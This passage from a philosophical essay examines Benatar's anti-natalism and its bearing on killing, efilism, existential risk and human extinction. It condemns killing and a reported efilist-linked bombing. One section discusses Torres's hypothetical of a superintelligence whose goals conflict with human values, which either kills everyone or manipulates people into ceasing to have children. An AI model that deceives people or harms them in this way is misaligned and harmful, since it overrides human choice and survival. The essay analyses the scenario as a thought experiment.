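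Leak thinks this shows a preference, perhaps born of fear, and not that annihilation is bad. Leak also says that if Limbo Man could have slightly more good things in a life that ended sooner, the shorter life would be the prudent choice. This is damaging to Benatar because everyone dies eventually. Living longer only postpones annihilation, so annihilation counts against dying now only to the extent that the delay is worth something. If a few extra pleasures are worth more than the delay, the delay cannot make up for years of serious suffering.

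Benatar could reply that the interest in going on living counts separately from the good and bad things to come. But he says little about why it does, as McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett complain. He has shown that anti-natalism does not strictly imply pro-mortalism, but he would probably have to weaken his claims in chapter 3 to make it plausible that most people are better off alive. Readers who find pro-mortalism incredible can take Leak's argument as a reason to doubt that lives are as bad as Benatar says.

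### Would killing still be wrong?

Even if Leak is right that most people would be better off dead, this would not give anybody permission to kill them. Leak says the argument is not about what anyone should do, and McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett discuss whether it is rational for people to go on living, not whether others may kill them.

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would do the patient good. Killing people against their will because their lives are not worth continuing would be a much graver wrong of the same kind. People have the authority to decide about their own lives even when they misjudge how good those lives are, as Benatar explicitly accepts they can. Leak's conclusion would therefore undermine Benatar's claim that killing usually harms its victims, but not his claim that it wrongs them.

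The harm to future people is a bigger problem. Benatar doesn't expect humanity to stop having children voluntarily, so someone might argue for killing everyone now to prevent later births. If a hundred billion more people would otherwise be born, killing the eight billion alive today would reduce the total harm unless it harmed each of them at least 12.5 times as much as a new life harms the person who lives it. Counting any suffering that the people killed would be spared would make the case for killing stronger. Since Benatar thinks a new life is a very serious harm, it is doubtful that being killed is so much worse.

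The negative total view, which considers only the amount of harm, therefore seems to favour the killing. Benatar leaves this view open when he asks whether people may have children as part of a phased extinction, but he cannot treat it as the whole of morality. He also needs a right not to be killed that holds even when violating it would prevent far more harm.

An absolute right not to be killed would be enough for Benatar to reject killing as a means to extinction. A very strong right might also be enough, but he would then have to say why preventing a hundred billion harmful lives would not override it. In chapter 6 he says that killing is wrong "without proper justification" but does not explain what would justify it. His best defence is that a killer takes control of a life that belongs to somebody else, and that other people's decisions to have children do not entitle anyone to take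 it. This would rule out killing even for someone who accepted everything Leak says about value, but not for someone who thinks that only total harm matters.

### Efilism and the last guinea pig

Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, holds that all sentient life should end. It grew out of YouTube videos by a man who calls himself Inmendham, and efilists often say they would press an imaginary red button to end all sentient life at once. Benatar agrees that coming into existence harms animals as well as people, and he notes in chapter 7 that other animals would go on suffering after humans had died out. The philosopher Patricia MacCormack has called him an "Efilist Philosopher".

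Benatar, however, regards the efilists' ambitions as "hubris". He thinks humanity's past conduct gives us no reason to see ourselves as "great mitigators of suffering". This practical objection would lose much of its force if people found a reliable way to end animal suffering, but his objection to killing does not depend on whether the plan would work.

Lawfare reports that a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025, injuring four people and killing himself. The Intercept (2025) reports that his website pointed to an efilist group on Reddit. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar condemns unjustified killing, and that condemnation applies to such an attack whatever the attacker believed about birth.

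Benatar's view on wild animals depends on what anti-natalism means. If it means that creating sentient beings is morally wrong, it does not usually apply to wild animals, because they are not moral agents, though people who helped them breed would be doing wrong. If it means that coming into existence has negative value, then it would be better if wild animals did not breed. He allows that there might then be some reason to prevent them from breeding, unless there were stronger reasons not to interfere, but this would not be a reason to kill animals that are already alive.

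The philosopher Matti Häyry, who favours extinction only if people choose it freely, uses a thought experiment to isolate this question. The last human being is dying and has a healthy guinea pig called Marzipan, who is also the last of her kind. Marzipan could live for quite some time, but her life would be miserable without human care. Should her owner painlessly kill her before dying? Killing her would prevent no births, so only her own interests are at stake.

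Häyry expected Benatar to say yes, partly because Benatar thinks people ought to have abortions early in pregnancy. But Benatar's view of abortion applies before a fetus becomes sentient, which he puts at about 28 to 30 weeks. After that, he thinks, it has at least a rudimentary interest in continuing to exist, and so does Marzipan. In an interview with Häyry, he said it would be right to end her life if she were suffering unspeakably now, but that the normal life she could expect for a significant period "makes this harder". He added that the dilemma was not distinctively anti-natalist.

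Benatar cannot leave this decision to Marzipan, as he would to a person. In chapter 7 he says the hardest cases are decisions made on behalf of beings who cannot judge for themselves. People who are unsure whether to create a life can play safe by not creating it, but he thinks people who are unsure whether to end a life have no equally safe option. By Leak's method, the owner should add up the good and bad in the rest of Marzipan's life and end her life if the bad is greater. Benatar's hesitation makes most sense if her interest in staying alive matters in addition to that sum.

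## Where Benatar and the existential-risk view part

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old and might continue for another billion, but a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to rebuild it.

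Concern about existential risk usually rests on the thought that it would be a great loss if no future generations existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to the survival or long-term potential of intelligent life from Earth, which need not be human. Beckstead, Singer and Wage grant that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but they think the absence of future generations would be far worse. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that Singer seems to have since moved away from this outlook.

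A simple formula expresses what it is worth to lower the risk:

value of lowering the risk = Δ*p* × *V*

Here Δ*p* is the increase in the chance that humanity survives, and *V* is the value of the future that survival would make possible, with extinction counted as zero. Torres reports a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a constant population and lifespans of 100 years. If so, raising the chance of survival by one in a million would add 500 million lives on average. Some estimates that include digital people in computer simulations across the universe reach 10⁵⁸ people.

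*V* is an average over many possible futures, and many who reason this way think some of those futures would be worse than extinction. Suppose survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −500. Then *V* is 40, so survival is still worth protecting, but ruling out the terrible future would be better still. In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) thinks extinction is bad mainly because it prevents good lives, but finds it implausible to deny that extinction now would be better than a million years of lives not worth living. He also thinks large enough benefits to people alive today could make up for the loss of even a long and happy future.

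Unlike these writers, Benatar thinks *V* is negative however well things go. If *N* more people will live and each life harms the person living it by *H*, then *V* is −*N* × *H*, so a larger future is worse. Benatar does not use this formula, but Visser's *Keeping Our Eggs in Earth's Basket* (2018) applies Benatar's arguments to Bostrom's numbers. Bostrom estimated that we lose between 10¹³ and 10²⁹ potential lives for every second we delay settling our supercluster of galaxies. Visser instead regards those potential lives as a reason never to leave Earth.

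Benatar would also have trouble agreeing with Parfit about the two wars. Killing the last 1%, about 83 million people today, would harm them, but it would also prevent all their descendants from being born. If they would have had enough descendants, then on his view the war that killed everyone would do less total harm than the war that killed 99%. Benatar does not discuss this comparison, and he would condemn anyone who started either war. He remarks that his argument is strangely optimistic, because humanity will certainly die out one day and things will then be as they should be.

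### Would an empty world be bad?

In chapter 6, Benatar considers three reasons why extinction might be bad: it might cut lives short, it might be bad for the people who come before it, and a world without people might be bad in itself. He accepts that killing usually harms those who die, and that the final people would suffer as society broke down around them. But he does not accept that a world without people would be bad in itself.

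Benatar argues that a world without humans would not be worse for anyone who might have lived in it. It would lack moral agents and rational thinkers and be a little less varied, but he suspects that people prize these things out of self-importance. He asks whether six-legged animals make the world better, and whether seven-legged ones would improve it further. Even if morality, reason and variety have value in themselves, he finds it highly implausible that they outweigh the suffering in human life.

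The question about legs is a good challenge to someone who values variety for its own sake, but a weaker one to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes. Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so anyone who values singing, friendship and jokes has reason to be dismayed that they will disappear. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, partly because of its capacities for language, moral thought and art. Visser's complaint that Frick assumes this without arguing for it is fair, but Benatar gives little argument for denying it.

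Benatar also points out that nobody would be left to regret the absence of people. But he thinks the absence of pain can be good even when nobody is there to enjoy it, so he needs another reason why the absence of art or knowledge could not be bad when nobody is there to miss it. He could say that only people's interests matter. Otherwise he must rely on the claim that suffering outweighs everything else, which depends on how bad lives are.

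Van Niekerk (2022), in *Can human extinction be morally desirable?*, argues that Benatar's position undermines itself. Only moral agents can make or assess a moral argument, so Van Niekerk thinks it makes no sense to argue that a world without them would be morally better. The universe had no sentient life for its first ten billion years, and he doubts that anyone can sensibly call that state morally preferable to ours.

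But people alive today make the judgement, and they are comparing futures they can affect. Someone writing a will can likewise judge what would be best after their death. Van Niekerk's argument would also prove too much. If nobody can say that an empty world would be better, nobody can say that it would be worse, so Parfit would be as mistaken as Benatar.

Van Niekerk also argues that courage and generosity would mean nothing in a world without danger or need, so a painless world would be a poor one. This may be a reason to accept some hardship in existing lives, but it gives little reason to create people who will need courage. Benatar is also not proposing a painless world with people in it.

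### Does it help to wait?

Benatar argues that, other things being equal, earlier extinction is better. Whenever humanity ends, the last people will either be killed or struggle on as society collapses. Delaying extinction would not prevent this suffering, and it would add the harm done to every generation born in the meantime.

Strictly, the number of births matters here, not the date of extinction. Benatar imagines an asteroid that makes the Earth uninhabitable in about twelve years, after roughly a billion more people have been born. If people had children at half the rate, the asteroid could arrive after twenty-four years without increasing the number of future people. His argument also assumes that the end would be equally bad whenever it came. A smaller last generation would mean fewer people suffering, so he leaves room for phased extinction.

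Even if he is right, each generation has a reason to put off the end. Handfield, in *A good exit*, explains this with a simple model in which humanity consists of *n* generations. The well-being of generation *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *p*ᵢ stands for the goods a generation produces and enjoys by itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for the goods it gets from later generations who carry on its projects. A generation that would otherwise be the last can therefore benefit by having successors. The successors may then be last instead, but they cannot complain that they would have been better off if humanity had ended earlier, since they would not have existed. If *p* is very low for the successors, their lives may make things worse overall even though their parents benefit.

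Handfield sets pessimists like Benatar aside and assumes that good lives make the world better. The conflict still arises eventually, because the Sun will engulf the Earth in about five billion years, and no other part of the universe will stay habitable forever. At some point every further life will be wretched, and people will have to choose between their own projects and an earlier extinction. Benatar thinks people already face this choice.

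### Are unlived lives a loss?

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks extinction would be the worst outcome that could practically happen. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, finds a gap in his explanation. McMahan uses an example from Jonathan Glover, in which everyone can take a pill that makes their lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, the pill raises each existing person's well-being from 8 to 10, and a great many future people, whose well-being would have been 10, never exist. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse, and only the loss to those future people could explain why.

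Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter morally and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, but thinks a loss can count against a future only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that future. Under this *loss distinction thesis*, neglecting a child makes things worse, but failing to create a happy child doesn't. McMahan has to refute the thesis before he can argue against extinction by counting the lives it would prevent.

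The thesis has much the same effect as Benatar's claim that absent pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Yet Roberts finds anti-natalism highly implausible. Roberts thinks that creating a third child makes things neither better nor worse if the child's life would go as well as the parents could make it and nobody else would be worse off. Benatar could agree only if the life contained nothing bad at all, whereas Roberts asks whether it is good on the whole.

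If every future person were happy, Roberts's position would make *V* zero. In McMahan's next example, we can populate a distant planet with a huge number of people whose lives are worth 10 and a much smaller number whose lives are worth −10. If only the misery counts, populating the planet seems wrong, a conclusion McMahan thinks is absurd. Roberts replies that we may populate it because each possible person has a very good chance of a happy life. Parents may likewise take a small risk with their child's welfare for a large chance of improving it.

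Benatar would reject the comparison, because an existing child needs the improvement, while a possible person needs nothing. Roberts says we may bring about the populated planet, miserable people included, but ranks it as a worse outcome than the empty one. Any long human future will also contain some miserable lives, so by the same ranking it seems worse than extinction. This is close to Benatar's view of outcomes, though Mogensen would dispute the step from "bad for some and otherwise neutral" to "worse overall".

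Roberts also worries that the expected-value formula could justify extreme sacrifices. If extinction is the worst thing that could happen, it might be right to make everyone's life far worse for the tiniest chance that humanity will survive forever. The problem remains if the sign of *V* is reversed, because a tiny chance of ending humanity could then justify equally extreme sacrifices.

### Should people stop an asteroid?

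Beckstead and colleagues estimate a chance of about one in a million that an extinction-sized asteroid will hit the Earth this century. Suppose one is on its way and people can deflect it. Benatar says that very imminent extinction would be worse for us, but also that earlier extinction would be better than later. He therefore has a reason to deflect the asteroid, since it would kill more than eight billion people who have an interest in living, and a reason to let it hit, since if it were deflected people would go on having children.

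As in the argument for killing everyone, if only total harm mattered, the harm avoided by preventing future lives could easily outweigh the harm to the living. If Sagan's 500 trillion people would otherwise be born, deflecting the asteroid would be justified only if being killed by it were about 60,000 times as bad as a whole new life.

Benatar cannot appeal here to a right not to be killed, because letting an asteroid hit people is not the same as killing them. He would need to appeal to a duty to rescue people that holds even when the rescue leads to more births.

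Benatar has good reason not to count the harm of descendants' lives against saving someone. A drowning child may have thousands of descendants, and if the harm of their lives counted against saving her, it would usually be wrong to save drowning children. It is much more plausible that a rescuer owes her help now and is not responsible for whether she has children later. Benatar values extinction only because it prevents harmful lives, and letting one child drown may prevent harmful lives too. If that does not justify letting her drown, it is hard to see why it should justify letting eight billion people die.

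In a 2021 essay for the New Statesman, the philosopher Roger Crisp says it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for an hour of torture. If that belief is correct, he suggests, it would be best to let the asteroid hit, and people should perhaps accept the loss to themselves and those close to them. His argument is conditional, and unlike Benatar's, it does not depend on every life being a harm.

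Visser also goes further than Benatar by saying there is no reason to prevent extinction, since the last people will suffer whenever they live. But a thirty-year-old killed by an asteroid loses decades of life she might have had if humanity had died out by having no children. Visser's main proposal, a ban on settling space, is easier to defend on anti-natalist grounds because almost nobody alive today would lose anything they expected to have. Visser leaves efforts against climate change and other threats for separate study, calling them "thorny issues".

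Van Niekerk complains that Benatar is unclear about how extinction should come about. The complaint is unfair when applied to causing extinction, since Benatar argues only for dying-extinction, but it is fairer when applied to disasters. Benatar compares earlier and later endings without saying whether people may allow a catastrophe to get the better outcome or must prevent it. He also does not say how much harm to the living would outweigh the harm of future lives.

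If Benatar accepts a duty of rescue, he could support much of the work to reduce existential risk, such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, for the sake of people alive now. But he could not support a shelter meant only to let a few survivors repopulate the Earth.

### Extinction caused by a superintelligence

Torres examines a different disaster, in which an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, has goals that conflict with human values and kills everyone. Torres is sceptical that this will happen but uses it to compare three kinds of view about extinction. All three can accept that extinction is bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or early death, but they disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards also matters. Torres tests them with a second scenario, in which the machine persuades everyone that Benatar's asymmetry is true, people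 freely choose to have no children, and humanity dies out over 120 years.

| Family of views | The machine persuades people to have no children | The machine kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further-loss | Very bad, because humanity loses its future | Very bad, and for many holders mainly because humanity loses its future |
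| Pro-extinctionist | Very good | Very bad while it happens, but the empty world afterwards is an improvement |

Parfit, Bostrom and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick all take further-loss views. Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres mostly favours an equivalence view, and so thinks there are strong reasons to prevent a violent extinction but doesn't count unlived lives as a loss. To judge a case where the machine kills everyone instantly and painlessly, people who hold this view would have to decide whether Epicurus was right that death harms nobody.

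Torres is right to put Benatar among the pro-extinctionists, and Benatar himself prefers dying out to killing. But Benatar's book does not discuss superintelligence, and some of the views Torres attributes to him are reconstructions. Torres says Benatar "would apparently claim" that the empty world would be positively good, because the absence of pain is good and the absence of pleasure is not bad. In Benatar's table, however, "good" only means better than the pain would have been, so he is committed to the empty world being better, but not to it being good in any further sense.

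Torres also describes killing-extinction as roughly involuntary and dying-extinction as roughly voluntary. Benatar instead distinguishes them by how people's lives end. If the machine secretly made everyone infertile, the result would be dying-extinction, even though no one had chosen it.

The two views may also differ on what counts as extinction. Torres points out that Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a superintelligence that replaced us might count as humanity's continuation. Benatar would care whether the machine was conscious, because he wants there to be no more conscious life. He would have no reason to welcome a machine that killed everyone and then created trillions of digital minds capable of suffering.

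### The animals left behind

If humanity alone died out, other sentient animals would go on suffering. People might one day learn to relieve much of that suffering, or to prevent wild animals from breeding without hurting them, but an early extinction would remove that chance. Someone who wanted to minimise suffering might even have to favour having children to continue the work. The work might never end, because sentient animals could evolve again from simpler organisms.

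The best reply is that a longer human future could easily mean more animal suffering. According to Visser, people slaughter more than 160 billion animals each year, and settlers in space might take animal farming with them. Future people would have to help wild animals enough to make up for this harm, and Benatar sees nothing in humanity's record to suggest that they would. He could add that creating people to look after animals treats those people as mere means, just as creating people to look after the old does.

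This reply gives anti-natalists good reason to doubt that humanity should continue for the animals' sake. It also makes the case for earlier extinction depend partly on a forecast. If people would eventually prevent far more suffering than they caused and endured, a later extinction would be better on the negative total view, and Benatar could keep preferring an earlier one only by appealing to a strong duty not to create people.
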